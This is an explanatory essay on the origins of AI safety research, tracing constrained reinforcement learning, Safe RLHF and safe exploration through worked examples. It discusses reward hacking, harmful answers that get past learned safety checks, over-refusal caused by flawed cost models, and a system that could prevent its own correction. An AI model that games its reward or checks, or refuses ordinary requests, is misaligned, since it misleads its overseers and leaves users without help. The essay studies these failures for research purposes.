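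The older literature they describe is plentiful in places, but engineers did not produce all of it. For exploration, it includes methods that optimise for the worst case instead of the average, and methods that keep a learner within a region from which it can always recover. For changed conditions, they draw heavily on econometrics, where statisticians had been estimating models with incomplete assumptions since the 1940s.

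There was earlier work on wrong objectives too, but it was scattered. Amodei and colleagues cite theoretical studies of wireheading, genetic algorithms that found formally correct but unexpected solutions, and advertising software that showed popular advertisements in larger type, which made them more popular. They also cite Goodhart's law, the economists' warning that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. On side effects, they mention a paper from more than twenty years earlier that called for formalising Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans. That paper dealt mainly with classical planning, in which a program works out its actions in advance.

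*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offers a reason why researchers had not studied side effects and reward hacking much. Side effects are more likely in complex environments, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its reward in a dangerous way. If this is right, earlier engineers overlooked little that they could have observed in their own machines.

The six researchers' account of how much others had done on exploration seems credible, because they knew machine learning well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Their statement about wrong objectives is less reliable, because they could easily have missed work published decades earlier under other names. They also came to the subject partly from outside machine learning. Two of them had already written informally about AI safety, and they say those writings inspired parts of the paper.

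Machine learning researchers' early reaction also fits the middle view. In *Current Issues in AI Safety*, a panel discussion, David Krueger, a professor at Cambridge, recalls that the researchers were "very hostile to the idea" when Russell and Bostrom first brought it to their attention. People can work on safe exploration for years and still dislike hearing that it belongs with superintelligence, so this hostility doesn't mean the idea was new to them.

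The middle view leaves open who deserves credit for the frame, because that depends on how the frame is defined. By 2008, the outsiders had the general argument that capable machines will pursue wrong goals and resist correction. *Concrete Problems*, written by machine learning researchers, arguably introduced the frame as a research programme that studies wrong objectives together with exploration and robustness.

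The three views part on five questions:

1. Does guarding a given objective count as alignment? A constrained Markov decision process limits how often the delivery robot may bump into people, but takes its reward for parcels as given. If the limit is part of saying what people want, safe reinforcement learning was doing alignment in the 1990s. If alignment starts only when someone doubts the reward, it was not.

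2. Is a wrong model the same kind of fault as a wrong goal? Better measurements will correct an engineer's mistaken estimate of how the robot steers, but no measurement of its motors will reveal that it should not throw parcels. The engineering view gains most from treating both as failures to do what the designer intended. Amodei and colleagues keep them apart, since in one case perfect beliefs would cure the trouble and in the other they would not.

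3. Did engineers ever doubt the objective? The outsiders' case needs them to have taken it on trust. Choosing the weights in a cost function already requires some judgement about what matters, but an engineer can adjust weights for years without asking whether the formula leaves something out.

4. Did the people who found exploits see a general problem? Amodei and colleagues reject the idea that each bad objective is merely one designer's mistake, and look for common causes. If researchers in digital evolution had already done the same, the frame was less new than the middle view supposes. If they only repaired each fitness function and told the story afterwards, they had the examples without the problem.

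5. Were the discoveries independent? By 2016 the lines of work had met, because *Concrete Problems* cites engineers, evolved circuits and MIRI together. The open question is what each group knew of the others before then.

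## Constrained reinforcement learning: limits added to a given objective

A limit on bumps does not change the delivery robot's reward for delivering parcels. Whether adding such a limit counts as alignment depends on what it lets a designer express that a reward cannot. This question did not arise in an early line of work on risk in decision processes, because that work used a single objective and changed only how cautiously the system pursued it.

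### Caution within a single objective

Expected reward treats a certain 10 points and an even chance of 20 or nothing as equally good. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, maximised the certain equivalent instead, which is the guaranteed amount that a decision-maker would accept in place of the gamble. With a constant attitude to risk, its usual form is

$$U=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

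where $R$ is the total reward and $\beta$ is negative for someone cautious. At $\beta=-0.1$, the even chance of 20 or nothing is worth about 5.7 points, so a robot that maximised $U$ would rather have a certain 6. Howard and Matheson gave procedures for finding the best policy, both for processes that end and for processes that run forever.

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, complained that most reinforcement learning researchers had ignored risk. His minimax criterion selects the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. A robot following it would avoid a corridor where a ceiling panel might fall on it, however small the chance. To learn such policies, Heger adapted Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how good each action is in each state. The later paper *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*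 calls the minimax criterion typically too restrictive.

Both criteria depend only on how the reward varies, which can be a poor guide to danger. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, which first appeared in 2005, illustrate the problem with a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them dangerous. A simulated agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, and entering a dangerous square ends the run. Every policy has the same worst case, so the worst-case criterion does not help. Variance does not help either, because heading for the dangerous squares as fast as possible produces no more variation in reward than heading for the goal.

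### A second quantity with a limit

Geibel and Wysotzki therefore defined risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, a state the designer has marked as dangerous or undesirable. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same number, for instance when human lives are at stake. With a large penalty for explosions, the best policy would generally avoid them, but the operator still wouldn't know how probable an explosion was. They preferred to maximise yield while keeping the risk below a threshold set by the user.

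This is a constrained Markov decision process. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, had already given a unified treatment of such problems, in which one controller has several objectives, such as delay and throughput, and minimises one cost subject to limits on the others. With a reward to maximise and one cost to limit, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

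where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $d$ the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk fits this form if a run costs 1 when it ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, since the expected cost is then the probability of an error.

The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian subtracts from the reward a charge for every unit of expected cost above the limit:

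$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

The price $\lambda\ge 0$ is called the multiplier. The policy maximises $L$, and the multiplier takes whatever value makes that maximum smallest.

Suppose the delivery robot has two routes. The fast one crosses a crowded lobby and earns 10 points, with 0.2 expected bumps per trip. The slow one follows a back corridor and earns 6 points with no bumps. The limit $d$ is 0.05. A robot that takes the fast route a fraction $q$ of the time earns $6+4q$ points at an expected cost of $0.2q$. The limit allows $q$ to be at most 0.25, so the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and earns 7 points. The Lagrangian is

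$$L=6+4q-\lambda(0.2q-0.05)=6+0.05\lambda+(4-0.2\lambda)\,q$$

If $\lambda$ is below 20, the last term is positive and $L$ is highest when the robot always takes the fast route. If $\lambda$ is above 20, $L$ is highest when it always takes the slow one. At 20, $L$ equals 7 however often the robot takes each route. The multiplier also measures how much reward the robot gains per unit increase in the limit $d$. Raising $d$ from 0.05 to 0.06 lets the robot take the fast route 30% of the time and earn 7.2 points, a gain of 20 × 0.01.

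The mixture of routes is typical. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that needs at most $M$ more actions than one that never randomises. The robot has one limit and needs one extra action, the second route. Geibel and Wysotzki considered only policies that never randomise, for efficiency and to make the agent's behaviour predictable. That restriction would keep this robot on the slow route, with 6 points.

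A learner does not know in advance that the right price is 20. It can start from zero and adjust the price after every round:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. With $\alpha=30$, each round on the fast route raises $\lambda$ by 30 × 0.15 = 4.5, and each round on the slow route lowers it by 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. The robot takes the fast route for five rounds, until $\lambda$ reaches 22.5, then the slow route for two. It then repeats a cycle of one fast round and three slow ones, so it takes the fast route a quarter of the time, as the best policy does.

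Geibel and Wysotzki adjusted their weight by a different rule. They began with the safest policy, which also shows whether any policy can meet the limit, and then gradually increased the weight on reward until the risk became too high. On their grid, with a limit of 13%, the chance of disaster exceeded the limit from two squares under the policy with the highest reward, but from none under the policy their method found. They also applied the method to a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the outflow should stay near a target while the tank's level stays within bounds. Other researchers had already formulated that task as an optimal control problem, so both the problem and its mathematics came from control theory.

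### Constrained Policy Optimization

In its first five rounds, the delivery robot had four times the permitted number of bumps. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out this weakness of learned multipliers: only the final policy is sure to meet the constraint. Its algorithm, CPO, tries to keep the policies during training within the limit too, and it works for neural networks with thousands of parameters. It calculates a new multiplier at each update instead of adjusting the old one.

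1. Run the current policy and estimate how small changes to it would affect reward and cost.
2. Among the policies close to the current one, choose the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit.
3. Check the result against the data, and shorten the step if it breaks the limit.
4. If no nearby policy meets the limit, forget about reward for the moment and take a step that only reduces cost.

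"Close" means that the average divergence between the old and new choices of action is at most $\delta$. Achiam and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this update can exceed the limit by only a bounded amount:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost that following the new policy for one step would cause in any state. The bound can be very loose. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound on the excess is about 1.3 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, but about 140 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. For tasks where the distant future matters, the evidence for CPO is therefore mainly experimental.

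Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or to collect green apples while avoiding red bombs. CPO stayed close to the limit in every task, while the learned multiplier often over- or under-corrected. A four-legged robot called the ant stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and the quantity being limited rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robot within its limit, but could greatly reduce its reward.

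Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1, the ant collected reward but accumulated massive costs, and with a penalty of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. In the example with two routes, the preferred route similarly switches abruptly at a penalty of 20, and no fixed penalty above or below 20 produces the mixture of routes that the designer wants.

### What a limit covers

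That result is a good reason to count constrained reinforcement learning as alignment. A designer can decide that one bump in twenty trips is acceptable, but she is unlikely to know that the right penalty for a bump is 20 points, a figure that would change if the routes did. Achiam and colleagues similarly argue that specifying a reward and constraints can be more convenient than designing behaviour through the reward alone. A designer who adds a limit on bumps accepts that the reward doesn't cover everything that matters, and she intends that limit as much as she intends the parcels to be delivered.

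But the limit protects only against harms she has named. Suppose colleagues record interviews in a room beside the back corridor, and the robot's motor spoils a recording on 30% of its trips that way. Because nobody has listed this harm, the rewards are still 10 and 6, the costs 0.2 and 0, and the limit 0.05. The best policy is still to take the fast route a quarter of the time.

| Policy | Reward | Expected bumps per trip | Expected spoilt recordings per trip |
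|---|---|---|---|
| No limit: always fast | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Limit on bumps: fast a quarter of the time | 7 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

If a spoilt recording is as bad as a bump, the limit has raised the expected harm per trip from 0.2 to 0.275, because it shifted the robot towards a harm that the cost leaves out. If the cost included both harms, the fast route would have an expected cost of 0.2 and the slow route 0.3. No mixture of the two could meet the limit of 0.05, and the designer would learn that she needs a third route.

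This is the problem of side effects that Amodei and colleagues described. Constraints add to the list of things the agent must take into account, but the agent still ignores anything left off the list. Adding constraints also doesn't check whether the reward itself is right. The robot that throws parcels through office doors stays within the limit on bumps as long as it hits nobody. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still engage in reward hacking.

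Guarding a given objective therefore counts as alignment when the designer can name the harm in advance, so the engineering view is partly right. Geibel and Wysotzki did more than patch a score, because they asked why yield and explosions should not be combined in one number. But they assumed that the engineer already knows which states are errors. A constrained Markov decision process has no term for how a system should treat things that nobody mentioned. It also doesn't address a system that would score better by preventing its own correction, unless someone has constrained that too.

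### Safe RLHF

Researchers now use the same mathematics to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. One preference then has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, since a refusal may be harmless but useless. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two and makes harmlessness a constraint. The researchers knew of no earlier work that combined safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

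Their annotators first labelled each question and answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 categories of harm that runs from hate speech to child abuse. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer wins the first ranking and a refusal wins the second. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings, together with the safety labels, train a cost model $C$. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the cost model estimates the probability that $y_1$ is the more harmful as

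$$\sigma\bigl(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A further term in its training pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

Ideally every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)]+d\le 0$$

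Here $\theta$ is the language model's parameters, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $d$ is now a margin of safety. The multiplier rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, as it did for the delivery robot. Because the limit applies to the average, very harmless answers can offset a harmful one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which meets the limit if the margin is zero.

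Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, and from the second round they also attacked the model themselves to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the model's Elo score, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, rose by about 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. GPT-4 judged the results from the learned multiplier better than those from any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they ranked the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

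This is strong evidence that constraints can reduce listed harms without making a model useless. It is much weaker evidence about other harms, because Dai and colleagues wrote some of their evaluation prompts for the same 14 categories. Their list includes misinformation about ethics, laws and safety, but not flattery or a confident mistake about medieval history. If such answers please the people who rank helpfulness, the constraint does not penalize the model for giving them.

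Much of the later work tries to strengthen the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and requires the model to meet it with high probability. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) drops the fitted reward model, treats a conversation as a process without a fixed end, and proves that its algorithms converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the constraints to every policy that runs during training, including those used only to collect feedback. Other papers try to reduce the computing resources the method needs. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that training the three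 models Safe RLHF requires takes a great deal of memory and computation, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off during text generation.

### When the cost model is wrong

When a method relies on a learned cost model, even a perfect guarantee applies only to the model's estimate of harm, which can be wrong. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that Dai and colleagues' cost model heavily penalises harmless answers that contain expressions such as "lock picking" or "dangerous", whatever the context. That model scored two safe example answers at 0.80 and 0.70, classing both as unsafe, while the paper's own cost model scored them at 0.05 and 0.35.

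*Certifiable Safe RLHF* blames the training method, which must rank one of two harmless answers as more harmful. That can be only part of the explanation, since a ranking determines the difference between two scores, and the safety labels should still push both scores below zero. The training data is another likely cause. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that words like "exploit" appear so often in safety training sets that models learn to refuse based on the word rather than the intent, because the word is the simpler pattern to learn.

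These measurement errors become more serious once training optimises against them. A language model can lower its measured cost by avoiding suspicious words, whether or not its answers do less harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the general pattern, in which optimising a proxy first improves the outcomes people want and then makes them worse. It lists excessive refusals among the common signs of this in early chat models.

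*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies the opposite error, in which the cost model passes a harmful answer. It considers systems that generate $N$ candidate answers, discard those that a learned safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. Safety hacking occurs when the returned answer passes the learned check but violates the true constraint. Its frequency depends on how likely the system is to generate such answers and how high their learned reward is. Choosing from more candidates can make it more common, even when the safety model is equally accurate. For example, if 1% of the answers that pass the check are unsafe, and these score higher than all the safe ones, the system returns an unsafe answer 1% of the time when one candidate passes, 9.6% when 10 pass, and 63% when 100 pass.

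The constraint is then a second objective that can itself be wrong. Some researchers nevertheless use constraints to limit gaming itself, as *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does in a simulated cleaning task. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an earlier method in which researchers train a model to maximise its reward, find the point at which a more trustworthy "gold" score begins to fall, and then train again with a constraint that stops the reward at that point. *IR³* (2026) estimates how much of a model's reward comes from exploits and limits that part, using a multiplier that works like an "automatic thermostat". Both methods need a measure of gaming that is better than the reward they are correcting. If the measure misses an exploit, the model is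 not penalised for it, just as the delivery robot was not penalised for the spoilt recordings.

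## Safe exploration: learning without irreversible mistakes

A limit on expected cost can still allow accidents while the learner is finding the right policy. The delivery robot can spend five rounds in the crowded lobby, bump into too many people, and then correct itself. But if it falls down the stairs, it can't continue learning. Research on safe exploration looks for ways to learn without any such irreversible accident.

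### Why a penalty comes too late

A reinforcement learner learns the value of an action by taking it. In a video game it can safely try everything, because the game restarts after each failure. A real robot may not recover from a fall, and a large penalty for falling changes its choices only after it has fallen, because until then its estimate of the value of rolling over an edge is whatever it started with.

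Suppose the robot has four moves at each step along the top of the stairs, one of which takes it over the edge, and picks a move at random 5% of the time. Even if all its other choices avoid the edge, it has a 72% chance of falling within 100 steps. Raising the penalty for falling from 10 points to 10 million doesn't change that figure.

A designer could tell the robot beforehand that stairs are dangerous, but then the designer's knowledge protects it, not its experience of the penalty. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) argue more generally that a learner in a high-risk environment cannot avoid every bad outcome without some outside knowledge, because a learner that explores randomly has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. Geibel and Wysotzki's method has the same problem if it has to learn its risk estimates from experience.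 A robot helicopter, for instance, would have to crash repeatedly to learn them.

Outside knowledge can come from a teacher's example. The winner of a 2009 helicopter control competition used an evolutionary algorithm whose first generation included neural networks that copied error-free teachers. García and Fernández warn that a good start is not enough, because the learner may still get into trouble when it explores beyond what the teacher did.

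### A backup policy and a learned estimate of danger

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at Siemens wanted to let a learner tune industrial plants. Their test case in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008) was a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine.

In one classification, a transition is fatal if its reward falls below a threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. A state is critical if some policy can guarantee this, but at least one action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

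The supercritical states are hard to spot because they can look excellent. In the simulation, fuel $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 0.05 per step. The humming $h$ and the reward $r$ follow

$$h_{t+1}=\max\left(2f_{t+1}h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right),\qquad r_t=4f_{t+1}^2-\left(\frac{h_{t+1}-f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2$$

and a reward below −1 is fatal. Arriving at a fuel level of 0.9 with humming at 5 earns about 2.3 points, roughly twice the average of the best possible policy. But even if the operator cuts the fuel at once, the humming rises to 8.5 and then to 13.6, where the reward is −4.7. Holding the fuel steady or raising it ends just as badly.

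The method works as follows:

1. Start in a safe state with a backup policy, a rule that leads the system back to familiar and safe conditions. The plant's existing controller will do if it is safe. Otherwise the learner derives a backup policy from recorded operation.
2. Before trying an action, estimate the lowest reward that would follow if the learner took it and then handed over to the backup policy. If the estimate is below the threshold, leave the action alone.
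3. When an action leads to an unknown state, let the backup policy take over, and use the lowest reward on the way back to improve the estimates.
4. Try all the acceptable actions close to the starting state before going further out.

Hans and colleagues ran this experiment twice. One run used a handwritten backup policy that raises the fuel at 0.4 or below and lowers it otherwise, which is safe because the humming dies down whenever the fuel stays under 0.5. The other learned its backup policy from a teacher's recording of 324 transitions. Neither run produced a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the area that a learner could safely explore. The learned backup policy was less safe, so the second run rejected some harmless actions and explored less of that area. A learning method trained on the data from either run still matched the best possible average reward of 1.166.

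The result depends on how well the estimates extend to actions the learner has never tried. Hans and colleagues leave open how large the errors for such actions are, and they had not yet tried the method on a real plant. Siemens thought the method worth protecting, and Hans, Schafer and colleagues (2013) hold a patent on exploration with a safety function, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*.

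Newer work on backup policies replaces the single estimate with a worst case. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, assume that the designer already has a cautious policy, perhaps from a simulator, and set a budget for total expected cost. At each step, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes its chosen action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the budget is 10 and the learner has used 6, an action with an estimated future cost of 3 may go ahead, but for one with an estimate of 5 the cautious policy acts instead. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this keeps expected cost within budget in every training episode with high probability. They report better safety and performance than rival methods on standard benchmarks, and they also tested the algorithm on real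 hardware.

### Keeping a way back

A learner can also judge an action by whether it could return to where it started afterwards. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) starts from ergodicity, the property that some policy leads from any state to any other. In an ergodic environment, a learner can eventually undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel write that most exploration algorithms assume this property for technical convenience, although few physical systems have it, since a robot helicopter, for example, cannot take off again after a crash.

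Their method therefore allows only exploration that keeps return likely. The user chooses a home state $s_0$ and a safety level $\delta$, and imagines recalling the learner at some random time $T$. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if some return policy $\pi_r$ satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{reach } s_0\ \text{by following } \pi_o \text{ until } T \text{ and then } \pi_r\bigr)\ \ge\ \delta$$

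The probability covers both chance events and whatever the learner does not yet know about its surroundings.

In their simplest experiments, the learner moves over squares with heights from 1 to 5. It can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of adjacent squares. The following map uses the same rules and allows moves only north, south, east and west. The robot's own rough map shows every height except one, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

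| | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 (home) | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 3 | wall | 3 |
| South | ? | 4 | 4 |

The square east of home is a one-way drop, because the robot cannot climb two levels back up. To return, it has to go clockwise around the wall and through the unknown square. It can get home if the unknown square's height is at least 2, which gives it an 80% chance. If the recall comes after the drop, a safety level of 0.9 forbids taking the drop straight away, while 0.7 allows it.

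Either level allows the robot to go south first, because it can step back home from there. From that square it sees the unknown height. If the height is 2 or more, the drop is safe at any level. If it is 1, no level above 0 permits the drop. An explorer that isn't required to be able to return might take the drop first and only then discover that it can't get back.

The definition requires one return policy that works well enough across all the possibilities, because a robot can be in danger even when a route home certainly exists. Suppose the route lies to the left on half of the possible maps and to the right on the other half, and a wrong turn is final. A robot that can't tell these maps apart may take the wrong turn and never get back.

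Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Their algorithm finds a good return policy and a pessimistic estimate of its chance of success from each state. It then solves a constrained Markov decision process to find the exploration policy expected to yield the most information while keeping that chance high enough. After each action, it updates its beliefs and repeats the process. The stricter condition makes the learner more cautious than the user specified. In one of their examples, the algorithm overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

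Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method on a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps, with terrain data from orbit. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. They measured how much it learned by the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of its height map.

| Safety level | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
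| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so caution led to more learning. But the best result came at a level that permits a 30% chance of being unable to return, and all four figures come from one stretch of terrain. The experiment also supports Moldovan and Abbeel's objection that Hans and colleagues' method relies on a best estimate of how the system behaves and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. When the rover used only average predictions to decide whether it could return, it did as badly at a level of 0.98 as with no requirement.

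The rover needed to know in advance its home, a rough map, the slopes it could manage and the accuracy of its sensors. Later methods require different prior knowledge. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the agent must still be able to return, but it starts from a set of points already known to be safe and extends that set cautiously, using less computation.

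Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, still start from such a set. They also assume a limit $L$ on how fast safety can change from place to place. If measurements near $s'$ put its safety score at no less than $l(s')$, and anything at or above $h$ is acceptable, then a state $s$ is also acceptable when

$$l(s')-L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert\ \ge\ h$$

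If a square's safety score is at least 8, the threshold is 5, and the score can change by at most 1 per square, then every square within three squares of it is certified as safe. The agent may enter a certified square only if it can get there and back through other certified squares. On Martian terrain data, Murali and colleagues found nearly three times as many safe states as an older method, in a fraction of the computing time and with no safety violations. Their advance is mostly in speed, which matters for a rover with a small computer.

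### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers can also use a Lyapunov function, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, to show that a system will stay safe. The function assigns each state a number that falls as the system moves. For a ball rolling on a flat surface, the number can be its kinetic energy. Friction keeps reducing it, so engineers know the ball will stop even if they haven't calculated where.

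In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) write that "the process of learning and exploring alternative behaviors may itself be costly or dangerous", and propose giving the learner only actions that lower a Lyapunov function $L$. If every action either reaches the target or lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$, the system reaches the target from state $s$ within $L(s)/\Delta$ steps, rounded up. The guarantee does not depend on the learning algorithm, and holds even if the learner chooses among the permitted actions at random.

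One of their tests was a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so it had to swing back and forth to gain energy. Its mechanical energy is

$$E=1+\cos\theta+\tfrac{1}{2}\dot\theta^{\,2}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $\dot\theta$ the speed. The energy is 0 when the pendulum hangs still and 2 when it balances. Once it reaches 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum coasts to the top. Perkins and Barto therefore used $L=2-E$. They designed two controllers, a strong one and a weak one, that each add at least a certain amount of energy every second, and let the learner choose between them. If that amount were 0.1, any sequence of choices would succeed within 20 seconds of pushing. The energy also never goes above 2, so the learner cannot swing the pendulum dangerously fast.

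They compared this learner with one that had simpler controllers and no guarantee, repeating each experiment 25 times.

| | Every action adds energy | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 learning trials that succeeded | 100% | 88.4% |
| Average time in those trials | 25.4 s | 317 s |
| Longest learning trial | 34.6 s | stopped at the limit of 900 s |
| Average time in the last 1,000 tests | 21.0 s | 18.7 s |

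The guarantee made early learning far better but left the final policy about 12% slower. Pushing against the pendulum's motion turns it around sooner, which helps later, but the restricted learner is not allowed to do this because it briefly lowers the pendulum's energy. Perkins and Barto expected some loss of speed and thought the guarantee was generally worth it.

Their guarantee is fixed in advance by someone who understands the physics. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, let the safe region grow as the learner collects data. They begin with a Lyapunov function $v$, a rough model of the system and a controller that works in a small region around the target. A statistical model then predicts the value of $v$ after each step, with a margin of error. The algorithm certifies the region where $v(x)\le c$ if, for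 every state $x$ in it apart from the target,

$$\text{worst-case next value of } v\ <\ v(x)$$

The system then moves downhill on $v$ from anywhere in the region, so it stays inside.

Suppose $v$ is 2.0 at some state, and the model predicts 1.5 for the next step, give or take 0.3. The worst case is 1.8, which is below 2.0, so the state passes. Further out, $v$ is 3.0 and the prediction is 2.6, give or take 0.6. The worst case is 3.2, which is above 3.0, so the state fails. The learner then takes measurements inside the certified region, at the points where it is least certain. If these reduce the margin at the outer state to 0.2, the worst case there falls to 2.8, and the state passes. Once all the states with values up to 3.0 pass, the region can expand to include them.

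Berkenkamp and colleagues stress that safe learning of this kind is impossible without further assumptions. They assume that the system responds smoothly, because otherwise a tiny change of policy could have drastic effects. They also assume that the margins of error accurately reflect the model's uncertainty. Control theory has long dealt with the gap between a model and the real plant, and here the learner narrows that gap as it learns.

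In their experiment, the algorithm balanced a simulated pendulum, starting from a model that gave it too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the algorithm had enlarged the safe region and trained a neural network that controlled the pendulum much better than the initial controller. The pendulum never fell, but the experiment used narrower margins than the theory requires, so the high-probability safety guarantee covers each state individually, not all states together. The method is also hard to scale because it checks the region point by point. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum with two dimensions needs 10,000 checks, while a machine with six dimensions needs a trillion.

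### The designer's part

Safe exploration was already an established field when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016. Hans and colleagues had set out to "define and address the problem of safe exploration" in 2008. A 2014 overview for roboticists conceded that absolute safety is impossible in a continuous and random world. García and Fernández published a much longer survey in August 2015. They define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to keep performance reasonable or respect safety constraints, during learning or in use. They divide the methods into those that change the quantity the learner optimises, to account for risk, and those that change how it explores.

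Computer scientists at universities and an industrial laboratory posed the problem of harm done while learning under its present name, proposed solutions and surveyed them, so the claim that outsiders invented alignment is false for this problem. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite both surveys as well as *Concrete Problems*, so by 2017 at least some researchers in the field were reading the alignment agenda too. Researchers' descriptions of the field have changed little since. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) also defines it by safety constraints during learning and deployment, and three of the survey's five open problems concern systems with several agents.

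Safe exploration shares alignment's concern with irreversible harm, but here the designer has already decided what counts as harm. Hans and colleagues identify danger by a low reward, so any kind of damage left out of the reward will be classified as safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues need a target and a safe region around it, and Murali and colleagues need a set of safe states and a measurable safety score. Moldovan and Abbeel are a partial exception. They reject defining safety as a list of safe states, because a state that is safe to visit once may be dangerous to visit too often. But somebody still has to choose the home state and decide what information a state includes.

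Choosing what the state should record is difficult because the method only checks whether the robot can return to its original state. If the delivery robot's state records only its position and battery, it can break a vase, drive back to the post room and count as safe. If the state also records the vase, the method forbids breaking it because the robot could not return to the original state. But a full record would also include the parcel, so the method would forbid a delivery if a colleague would open the parcel and throw it away. Distinguishing a broken vase from a finished delivery requires knowing what people want, which is the problem of the wrong objective again.

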